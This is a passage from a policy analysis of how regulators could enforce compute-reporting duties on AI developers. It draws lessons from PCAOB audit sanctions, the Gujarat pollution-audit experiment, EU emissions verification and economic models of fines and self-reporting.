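Some false reports come to light because two firms have to report the same fact. FindKnowDo's *PCAOB Sanctions Accounting Firms for Reporting Failures* describes a firm that denied playing a substantial role in an audit, although another firm's Form AP contradicted it. The regulator told the firm about the error four times, but the firm corrected its report only when the enforcement division stepped in. Disclosure by members of Congress would work better if brokers also had to report the members' trades.

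The PCAOB can discipline individuals when the failure is more serious than a late form. In July 2026 it barred the managing partner of Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm, for at least two years, according to *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026). He had let six audits go out without the required quality review. He must complete 40 hours of extra training before he can ask to return.

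Audit firms have less to fear from the PCAOB than they did two years ago, although an attempt in Congress to abolish it failed. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). More than a third of its cases from 2022 to 2024 came from sweeps, in which it checked many firms at once for the same violation, such as a late or missing Form AP. Ho (2026), in *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025*, reports that the large sweeps stopped in 2025 and that the 2026 budget cut the enforcement division's funding by 15%.

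New leaders took over the PCAOB in early 2026, and the Zhen Hui order was the first under them. The chairman of the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, wants enforcement to focus on cases that protect investors, and Ho notes that some of the earlier Form AP cases involved no harm to investors. A compute regulator should expect the same complaint about fines for late filings, and the same temptation to drop them when its leadership changes.

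### Whom to hold responsible at an AI developer

The law requires each official to file their own disclosure report, so it is clear who is responsible if one is missing. Responsibility for a compute report is less clear, because one team plans the run, another manages the chips, and a lawyer may send the email. A regulator can't refer a whole company for discipline when a report doesn't arrive, so the law would have to name the responsible person before the deadline, preferably by position, such as the chief executive or the executive in charge of computing. New York already collects three contacts for official inquiries from each large developer, but a contact isn't responsible for the contents of a report.

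It is also harder to find a body with power over that person. Machine-learning engineers don't need a licence, so no board can suspend them. That leaves four main routes.

| Route | What the person or company could lose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by an executive | The right to hold a similar post, or liberty if the executive lied | Requires legislation |
| Discipline by the employer | Job, promotion or bonus | The employer may have wanted the report to be late |
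| Government contracts | Federal business, usually for up to three years | The government may need the developer's models |
| Prosecution | A criminal record, a fine or prison | Slow, and usually requires proof of intent |

Certification by an executive is the most promising option. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, also requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies to certify the companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

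For compute, the certificate could state that the reported figure is correct and that the company did no other runs above the threshold. The executive should also have to confirm that someone has checked the chip records and included fine-tuning, because otherwise they could sign without knowing whether the report is accurate and later claim good faith. The named executive would also have to be responsible for filing the report, since the certificate only helps if the report is filed.

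A developer might give the job to an in-house lawyer, who does have a licence to lose. That would make referral easier, but an executive who can stop the training run is a better choice, because the lawyer may know very little about the run and have no power to delay it.

Legislators also have to choose what triggers a referral. Evidence that someone knowingly filed a false figure should be enough the first time. For lateness, a count of late reports is easier to apply, but it must allow for ordinary disorganisation. Suppose developers file 15% of their reports late, at random, and the regulator looks at the last eight reports from each. About a third of developers would have at least two late reports, and about a tenth would have at least three. With a dozen developers, a trigger of two would refer about four executives for discipline at any time, while a trigger of three would refer about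 one.

The executive would then need a fair hearing, with notice of the accusation, access to the evidence and a decision by someone who didn't bring the case. Two anonymous auditors challenged the PCAOB's disciplinary proceedings in court, and a federal district court ruled for the regulator on 30 September 2026 (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). Jarkesy is the 2024 Supreme Court decision that gave people a right to a jury when the SEC seeks fines for fraud. A federal compute regulator that fined executives after an internal hearing would probably face a similar lawsuit.

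### Scapegoats and uncorrected errors

Personal responsibility can deter executives because they bear the risk of discipline but receive only a small part of what the company gains. Suppose the developer that saves $500,000 by hiding a run has a one-in-twenty chance of being discovered, the responsible executive earns $2 million a year, and a successful referral leads to a two-year bar. If one referral in four succeeds, the executive's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.25 × $4 million = $50,000. An executive whose bonus would rise by $5,000 has no financial reason to take that risk. A founder who owns a quarter of the company would gain $125,000 and might take it.

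Companies can also insure executives against some fines or repay them. They can't serve a bar on someone's behalf.

Scapegoating is a serious objection. Late filers in Congress often blame somebody else. Meuser blamed his brokerage, and Guest said a compliance firm had missed the sales. These explanations may be true, but the House committee's guidance holds members "personally responsible" for incomplete or inaccurate information, according to NOTUS (2026). Members therefore cannot pass the legal duty to an adviser, even if the $200 fee gives them little reason to choose a better adviser.

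At an AI company, those in charge might blame an employee instead of an outside firm. If the regulator left discipline to the employer, the company could dismiss a junior engineer, promise better procedures and keep whatever it had gained. That engineer might have warned managers about the deadline, and might also be the regulator's best witness. A rule that holds a senior executive responsible and bars them from delegating that responsibility reduces this danger. But it could also punish an executive whose staff lied to them, so discipline for a false figure should require proof that the executive knew it was false or ignored clear warnings.

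Personal penalties can also discourage people from correcting mistakes. The House charges its late fee on amendments as well as original reports, so a member who finds a missing trade six months later owes $200 for disclosing it but can avoid the fee by saying nothing, unless someone notices. A $200 fee hardly matters, but an executive who could lose a career by admitting that a compute figure left out fine-tuning might prefer to stay quiet and risk the one-in-twenty chance of discovery.

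The PCAOB's cases suggest a way around this. KKM, an American audit firm, left one engagement off its annual report and didn't correct it. The PCAOB fined the firm $25,000 only after several attempts to resolve the matter had failed (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Sanctions Two Audit Firms*, 2024). A compute regulator could likewise refer an executive only if an error remained uncorrected, say, 14 days after a written notice, and could promise not to count an honest error that the developer reported first. A knowingly false report would still lead to a referral, because otherwise a developer could lie until the regulator became suspicious and then correct the figure without penalty.

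## What independent checks did to emissions reports

Many factories report their own pollution, much as AI developers calculate their own compute, and have a similar reason to understate it. Pollution reports are easier to test, because an inspector can return to the same chimney a few days later and take another reading. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists used repeat readings to find out how often auditors filed false figures and whether better incentives would stop them. The EU's carbon market also relies on private checkers, but if a company files no acceptable report, the authority substitutes a cautious estimate of its own, a rule that would be useful for compute.

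### Auditors that the plants chose and paid

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimneys, and sent a report by 15 February the following year.

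The board recertified audit teams every two years and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

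The board didn't trust the audits and barely read them. Manufacturers went to court to have the audit scheme abolished because nobody used the reports. The Gujarat High Court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to file these audits, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

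- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant had to use the one it got.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

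Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had not known this might happen, so the researchers could compare the auditors' usual reports with a second measurement.

The clearest sign of cheating was the number of readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, this is the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

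| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% of the repeat readings did. Auditors seem to have picked figures that looked legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, they reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, compared with 56% in the repeat measurements. The new system cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%.

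About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence for a fall in air pollution.

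Pollution probably did fall, but the estimated size of the drop also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the average reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons for thinking the high readings were genuine, including the plants' past violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants, which the board was most likely to punish, made almost all the reductions. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. More accurate reports changed behaviour where a plant had reason to fear the board's response.

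### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, whether random assignment of auditors, central payment or repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee does little if nobody checks the auditor's work, and repeat readings deter little if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

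When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. But the bonus began for all of these auditors at once, at the start of the year, so something else that changed then might have contributed to the jump.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new system, so the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

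Better audits improved the reports that plants submitted but didn't clearly lead more plants to file, which is the most sobering result for a compute regulator. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new system and 74% under the old one submitted an audit. In the second year, the shares were 70% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or claimed that the duty didn't apply to them. Others chose to risk the penalty, and the results suggest that the plants that didn't file under the old system included especially dirty ones.

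The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, and a benefit of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if auditors and the people checking them began to collude.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited which plant. J-PAL also mentions a fixed price in the statewide scheme, but not repeat readings or a bonus for accuracy. If the state dropped those two measures, the experiment is weaker evidence that its scheme works, because the researchers considered monitoring essential.

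### Extra inspections did much less

The same team also tested whether the board could reduce pollution just by sending its own inspectors more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a sample of 960 plants, 481 of which got extra inspections. Each of these was due one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections.

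*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly, and attributes this to poor targeting, because the experiment assigned the extra visits at random. When the board chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model, so it is less certain than the experimental result, but it fits Harrington's argument for watching some firms more closely than others.

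The random checks in the two experiments served different purposes, so their results need not conflict. In the audit experiment, random repeat readings tested auditors who wanted to keep good contracts. In the other experiment, random inspections tested plants, which the board would probably not have punished severely for moderate violations. A compute regulator could therefore repeat a random sample of auditors' work and concentrate its own inspections on developers it had reason to doubt.

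### How the EU carbon market checks emissions

In the EU Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories and airlines must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Because allowances cost money, operators save on every tonne they don't report.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) requires a company running a site to have an approved monitoring plan that sets out which emissions it will count and how. A similar plan would be valuable for compute. A developer and regulator could agree before a run, for instance, whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, so the developer couldn't choose the most convenient method after seeing the total.

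At the end of the year, the operator reports its emissions and hires an accredited verifier to check the report for misstatements. EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law website, defines these as omissions, misrepresentations or errors, excluding the measurement uncertainty that the rules permit. The verified report is normally due by 31 March.

A misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it exceeds 5% of reported emissions for most sites, or 2% for those emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year. This is much stricter than the 30% margin in the Commission's compute guidelines. A 5% test would be unrealistic for compute figures from the two formulas, since even the honest estimates for Meta's Llama model differed by 16%. It might work if developers kept reliable chip records and agreed on how to count.

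A smaller misstatement can also be material if it could change how the authority treats the report. This part of the definition suits compute thresholds well. If a developer reports 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 1.01 × 10^25, the error is only about 3%, but it determines whether the EU's systemic-risk duties apply.

The Gujarat results are a reason to be cautious about this system, because here the operator also chooses and pays its verifier. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. European verifiers need accreditation, and their national authorities can check their work, so they may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors. But Gujarat certified its auditors too, so accreditation alone is weak reassurance.

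### Fines for late allowances and wrong reports

An operator that doesn't surrender enough allowances on time owes €100, plus inflation since 2013, for each tonne it hasn't covered, and the authorities publish its name. It must also still surrender the missing allowances, so a company that is 10,000 tonnes short owes at least €1 million on top of the 10,000 allowances.

This penalty is enforced strictly against late companies. Swedish firms that had enough allowances failed to surrender them in time and blamed an internal administrative breakdown, according to Mondaq. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) held that they still owed the penalty. The court also upheld the penalty in a case about an insolvent German brickworks, summarised in InforMEA's *Bitter v. Bundesrepublik Deutschland*.

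The court was more lenient in the one clear case of misreporting among these. Nordzucker, a German sugar company, left a drying facility out of its emissions report, and an expert verified the report anyway. According to Climate Case Chart's *Germany v. Nordzucker AG*, the German authority found the omission, and the company then corrected its report and surrendered more allowances. The authority still imposed a €106,920 penalty.

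The Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) ruled that the automatic penalty doesn't apply when a company has surrendered enough allowances to match its verified report, even if that report understated its emissions. National governments can set other penalties for the understatement. Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice rules on consequences for operators who understate emissions* describes the understatement by Nordzucker, the company in the case, as a mistake, which makes the ruling easier to defend.

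Under these rulings, a fine for lateness is more certain than a fine for a wrong figure. The Swedish firms had enough allowances but owed the full penalty because they missed the deadline, while Nordzucker had too few and avoided the penalty because a verifier had approved its report. Under a compute law, an auditor's approval should not protect a developer that knowingly supplied false records. The rulings can't show how common misreporting is, because undiscovered errors never reach a court.

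### The authority's cautious estimate

An operator that files nothing still needs allowances. Article 70 of the monitoring rules, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires the authority to make a "conservative estimate" of emissions if the operator has missed the deadline for a verified report, or if its report breaks the monitoring rules or hasn't been properly verified.

Here, a conservative estimate is one that is unlikely to be too low. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013), non-binding guidance on an earlier version of the rules, suggests aiming for a figure that equals or exceeds the true one 95% of the time. It suggests that the authority first work out which data are missing and ask the operator for substitutes, then consider a site visit, and then choose a method and a safety margin.

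The guidance distinguishes missing data from a missing report. It describes the most common problem as an operator forgetting to send its report or a verifier not having finished. If the monitoring data exist, the authority can use them without adding a margin. A compute regulator should likewise save its most pessimistic assumptions for developers that won't produce their records.

When data are missing, the guidance warns against using one standard margin for every case, because 2% may be too much for one gap and too little for another. It recommends that the authority and operator agree on an expected value and a value that the true figure is extremely unlikely to exceed. The authority treats the difference between these values as a 99% margin and multiplies it by 1.96/2.58, or about 0.76, to get a 95% margin.

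### A default figure for training compute

Suppose a developer files nothing for a quarter. The regulator knows from public announcements that it has 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the developer doesn't answer a request for records. The regulator then assumes that:

- all 20,000 chips worked on one model for the full 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds;
- each chip has the H100's 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second;
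- the chips reached 60% of that speed, the top of the usual range.

The default figure is

20,000 × (7.776 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.60 ≈ 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The exact assumptions hardly matter for the EU's threshold of 10^25, because the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 even if the chips reached only 10% of their peak speed. At 60% of peak speed, any developer with more than about 2,200 H100s could pass the EU threshold in a quarter.

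The American states' threshold of 10^26 is a harder case because the default estimate falls just below it. The estimate would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 if the regulator assumed the full rated speed, or to 1.8 × 10^26 if it assumed the developer had used the faster 8-bit format at 60% of its rated speed. A developer's lawyers would attack either assumption, so the law or a regulation should fix the values in advance.

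If the developer cooperates, the regulator can use the Commission's method to replace the 60% utilisation figure. If they agree that 40% is the expected utilisation and that anything above 55% is extremely unlikely, the 95% margin is the 15-point gap multiplied by 0.76, or about 11 points. The resulting utilisation of 51% gives a default of about 7.9 × 10^25. Records would lower the default much further. If the developer proves that 12,000 of the chips spent the quarter running finished models for customers, the remaining 8,000 give 3.7 × 10^25 at 60%. To get below 10^25, it would have to show that about 17,800 of its chips were not used for training.

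This shifts the burden of proof to the company that has the records. A developer that trained nothing could avoid the default by filing a short statement saying so, like the affirmations in the abandoned American rule.

However, a default estimate of a developer's compute would need legal consequences attached to it. In the carbon market, an operator must surrender another allowance for each tonne the authority adds to its estimate, but an AI developer already over a threshold loses nothing when its FLOP estimate rises. If a developer failed to report, the law would have to treat its newest model as above the threshold, with all the duties that follow, until the developer proved otherwise. The law would also need a fine for the missing report, because a developer that had always expected to be over the threshold would lose nothing by accepting the default.

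The estimate also depends on the regulator having a complete list of the developer's chips. If the developer in the example secretly rented another 30,000 H100s and ran all 50,000 at 40%, it could have used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The default, which is meant to be cautious, would then be 40% too low and below the states' threshold.

The Commission's guidance also lets authorities fill some gaps with an estimate based on an operator's historical records, plus two standard deviations. For compute, this would have the same flaw as the FEC's use of earlier reports, because training runs grow so fast.

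### Where compute differs from pollution

The repeat reading is the hardest part of Gujarat's audits to copy. A factory's boiler is usually still running ten days after an audit, but a training run happens once and costs tens of millions of dollars, so nobody will repeat it to check a number. A second checker would have to either examine records from the finished run, which the developer may have altered, or take measurements while the chips are still working. Measuring during the run is better, but the regulator has to hear about the run before it ends, so late notice can also ruin an accuracy check.

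Continuous measurement would help, and Gujarat has tried that too. In Surat, 344 factories had devices that sent live readings of their particulate emissions to the authorities. Half of the factories joined a new emissions market and cut pollution by 20% to 30% compared with the rest, according to J-PAL. Both groups had the devices, so the result is evidence that the market worked, but little evidence of how much the monitoring contributed. No comparable tamper-resistant meter exists yet for chips.

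Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for compute audits than they were in Gujarat. Measuring wastewater reveals little that a rival textile mill would pay for, but an auditor who reconstructs a training run may learn the model's size, the amount of data and which experiments failed. If random assignment sent that auditor to a competitor the next year, both developers would reasonably object. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books. Compute auditors could serve fixed terms of perhaps three years, with a ban on working for rivals during the term and for some time after.

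It might also be hard to find enough auditors to assign. The Gujarat scheme used 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, with separate engineering colleges to check their work. Few people outside the largest developers have managed a frontier training run, and many of those people own shares in a developer or hope to work for one again. If only three firms qualified, it would make little sense to rank auditors by accuracy and pay bonuses on that basis, and a developer could guess which firm would audit it. The regulator might do better to employ some specialists itself, paid for by a levy on developers.

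The small number of developers makes other parts of the job easier. A regulator with 20,000 plants has to sample, but a dozen developers would file only 48 reports a year. A compute regulator could check a 20% sample, or about ten reports, plus every report near a threshold. Gujarat's false readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, so compute figures between 0.75 × 10^25 and 10^25 should be checked early. The economists had hundreds of readings and could prove cheating from the pattern. A compute regulator would have too few reports to do that, but it would know which chip records to ask for first.

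## Whether punishing late reports is enough

A regulator with no auditors and no access to chip records could still fine developers that miss a filing date. There is a decent case for stopping there, at least at first, because enforcing deadlines costs much less than checking reports. But that case depends on a large fine for false reports and a real chance that someone will expose them.

### The case for enforcing only the deadline

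An official can prove that a report is late by comparing its due date with its filing date. If the law fixes the due date, the developer has little to dispute. The Federal Election Commission closed nearly 4,000 late-filing cases in about two decades using a published formula and a short list of accepted excuses. In a dispute over a compute figure, by contrast, experts would argue about chip utilisation, discarded synthetic data and the margin of error.

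A deadline also makes the developer put a dated figure in writing, and a false figure is easier to prosecute than a failure to report. Other people can check the figure too. An engineer who knows that a run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP can recognise a report of 0.9 × 10^25 as false, and an investigator who obtains chip records in an unrelated lawsuit can compare them with the reported figure.

The risk of exposure also builds over time. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a leak or a lawsuit reveals a false report, and the regulator can act on it for five years. The chance of exposure over those five years is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%, even if the regulator never checks. The expected penalty is then about $42 million if the fine for a false report is $300 million, and about $141,000 if the fine is $1 million.

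Checks take staff time and put secrets at risk. Heim and colleagues expect that governments would need extra capacity even for spot checks on cloud companies. They also warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained, because the weights of leading models are so valuable. If most developers are honest, most of the companies exposed to that risk would have done nothing wrong.

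It is unclear how many developers would report honestly. Heim and colleagues think companies' own reports may not always be reliable, because the incentives to obscure the results are growing. A developer with a lot to gain from lying has to believe that exposure is likely and would be expensive before it will report honestly, and a fine for late reports doesn't convince it of either.

### Four choices for a developer

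Suppose a developer can save $20 million by avoiding the duties that apply above a compute threshold, and the regulator fines developers $1,000 for each day a report is late. The developer can report the true figure on time, report it a year late, report a false figure on time, or never report.

The table compares the expected cost of each choice. It assumes that a developer that reports late still has to meet all its duties, and that a developer the regulator catches pays the fine but keeps what it saved.

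| Developer's choice | Only lateness punished, no checks | 10% chance of a $1 million fine | 10% chance of a $300 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and on time | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| True and a year late | $20.365 million | $20.365 million | $20.365 million |
| False and on time | $0 | $100,000 | $30 million |
| Silent about a run the regulator doesn't know of | $0 | About $137,000, including a year's daily fines | About $30 million |

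If the regulator punishes only lateness, at $1,000 a day, a false report filed on time draws no fine, while a true report filed a year late draws $365,000 in fines on top of the duties. Not reporting at all costs little even if the regulator knows that a report is due, because the fines would take almost 55 years to reach $20 million.

A $1 million fine for false reports can't deter this developer even if detection is certain, because a false report saves it $20 million. A $300 million fine deters it once the chance of detection exceeds 20/300, or about 6.7%. The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. New York, Illinois and California cap them at between $1 million and $3 million.

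Late fines can also make honest reports less accurate. A developer that finishes a run just before the due date may not yet have a final total for the compute it used. It can file a rough guess on time and avoid a fine, or file an accurate figure 30 days late and pay $30,000. To avoid this, the regulator could accept a provisional range on the due date and set a second deadline for the final figure.

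These results depend heavily on the $20 million figure. If the duties cost only $500,000, as in the earlier examples, a $300 million fine deters once the chance of detection exceeds about 0.17%. If hiding a run lets the developer earn $150 million by releasing a model early, even the $300 million fine deters only when the chance of detection exceeds 50%.

The regulator could also recover the savings when it catches a developer. The developer then complies when *p* × (*F* + *G*) > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *G* the amount saved. With a $1 million fine, the chance of detection needed falls from an impossible 2,000% to about 95%, so the fine works only if the regulator catches nearly everyone. With a $300 million fine, it falls only from 6.7% to 6.25%.

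The assumption about late developers favors the regulator. If a year's delay let the developer escape even 2% of its duties, it would save $400,000 and pay $365,000 in fines, so the daily fine wouldn't even deter lateness.

Reputation might deter a developer where the fine is too small. If discovery costs it *R* in lost customers or investment, it complies when *p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, *R* would have to exceed $199 million. A large developer could plausibly lose that much if a government cancelled its contracts. But *R* is also multiplied by the chance of detection, so inspections are still needed even if reputational damage makes a large fine unnecessary. Bad publicity is also more certain for a developer that reports late than for one that reports dishonestly, because anyone can see that a name is missing from a public list.

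Lying can cause a company problems even if nobody finds out. Several employees have to go along with a false figure, and some of them may refuse or resign. This risk probably keeps many companies honest, but legislators can't count on it to deter the developer with the most to gain from lying.

### Why owning up should cost less

A developer that has filed a false figure may later consider correcting it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out when someone in that position would come forward. They note that Arun Malik independently analyzed self-reporting in a 1993 article on pollution.

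In their basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. Someone who admits it pays a sum *r*, and the authority doesn't examine them. The authority examines everyone else with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on the violators it finds. A violator who cares only about money confesses when

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

With a 10% chance of detection and a $300 million penalty, the developer should confess if correcting its report costs no more than $30 million.

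If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, violators expect to pay the same as before, so the discount doesn't encourage anyone to break the rule. But the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine the people who confess. Violators who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking a larger one.

The discount equals *s* × (1 − *p*), so it has to be large when detection is unlikely. In the example it is $270 million, or 90% of the full penalty. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real laws often offered too small a discount, even where violators had a good chance of escaping punishment. They would give a large discount to someone who confesses before the authorities have much evidence and a small one to someone who waits until the evidence is substantial. A developer that corrects its figure the day after the regulator asks for its chip records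 should therefore get only a small discount.

Correction can also be too cheap. If the developer could save $20 million with a false report and correct it later for $5 million, it would lie first and confess afterwards. To prevent this, the charge for a deliberate falsehood must be more than the developer gained but no more than it expects to pay by staying silent:

*G* < *r* ≤ *p* × *s*

In the example, the charge must be between $20 million and $30 million. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, the upper limit falls to $100,000, and no charge can satisfy both conditions. If nobody checks reports and nobody leaks, the upper limit is zero, and a developer has no financial reason to confess, even if confessing is free. Leniency therefore can't replace checks, though it can make them more productive.

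A developer that finds and corrects its own honest mistake should pay a much smaller fine. It could instead be required only to carry out the duties it missed. If the correction counted as an offence under a repeat-offence rule, the mark on the developer's record could hurt it more than the fine.

*Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) reaches a related result with a model in which firms must report their own pollution. Under plausible conditions in the model, lower fines for non-compliance lead to more compliance. For compute, this is a reason to be lenient with a developer that admits a breach, but not with one that files a false report.

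Kaplow and Shavell also considered whom to check in a version of the model with several harmful acts. They would impose the maximum penalty for lying and no extra penalty on people who told the truth. They would check people who claimed to have done nothing harmful most often and wouldn't check those who admitted the worst acts.

This transfers well to compute. A developer that reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP accepts the full set of duties and has no obvious reason to exaggerate, so checks should concentrate on companies that report figures below the threshold or claim to have nothing to report. If the $20 million cost of the duties takes the place of the charge for admitting the worst act, the model's formula for how often to check those companies gives

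(20 − 0) / (300 − 0) ≈ 6.7%

which is the break-even chance from the table. For a company that accepts a lighter set of duties costing $5 million, the rate falls to (20 − 5) / (300 − 5), or about 5.1%.

These rates assume that checks catch every false report they examine, which is optimistic for compute. If checks miss half of the false reports they examine, the regulator has to check twice as many companies, or 13.3% of those that claim to be below the threshold.

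Errors that punish honest developers are more troubling. Kaplow and Shavell point out that under their ideal scheme every guilty person confesses, so anyone punished for a false report is innocent. Real violators won't all confess, but honest companies could still be punished. If the regulator checks 13.3% of honest reports and wrongly concludes in one check out of 50 that the developer lied, each honest report carries an expected fine of about $800,000. That is a good reason to require proof of intent before imposing a $300 million fine.

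Even a well-designed discount won't get everyone to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell note that some people underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, some don't know they have broken a rule, and others have reason to think detection is unlikely. A developer that owns its data centres may well be in the last group.

### When a small fine becomes a price

So far, the daily fine has been too small to prevent false reports. A small fine might also make lateness worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that more parents collected their children late from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, after the centres introduced a small fine.

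They followed ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks they only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. The six centres removed the fine at the start of week 17, and counting continued for four more weeks.

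| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals dipped to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine but had risen to about 17 by the fourth week. They stayed high even after the fine ended.

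Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The parents' contract had not specified the consequences of coming late. Parents may have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child, and then learned from the notice that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Or they may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse and begun to treat it as a service they could buy.

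They expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness, and mentioned that many American centres charge a substantial fee that grows with the delay. The Haifa fine was the same whether a parent came ten minutes late or an hour late.

A later study casts doubt on how general the effect is. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, using written scenarios that recreated the Haifa conditions. Participants expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their original behaviour when it ended. They showed very little sign that the fine had weakened their social reasons for being punctual.

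People's predictions about themselves in a survey are weaker evidence than what parents actually did, as Metcalf and colleagues partly concede. The Haifa study, though, tested a fine at only six centres, all in one part of one city. It shows that a small fine can backfire, but not how often.

AI developers are also unlike parents who feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. The explanation based on information fits developers better, because their lawyers will read a schedule of fines to find out the worst that can happen. The 10-shekel fine in Haifa was about 0.2% of an average monthly salary, while New York's $1,000 fine is about 0.002% of monthly revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue.

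Late filing in American campaign finance fell after late fines began, which suggests that a compute fine need not backfire, though the spread of electronic filing at the same time may also explain the drop. A regulator could reduce the risk of a fine backfiring by announcing a further step, such as inspecting the developer's records if a report is still missing after 30 days. New York's ban on operating without a disclosure statement has a similar purpose.

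### Guidance, large fines and a few checks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute and report the high-risk ones. They wanted the regulator to coach companies on how to comply, but also to show that it would impose "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance".

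The lesson comes from banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce the duty and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. The penalty was not ruinous for a large bank, so the news that regulators had begun enforcing the law may have mattered more than the amount.

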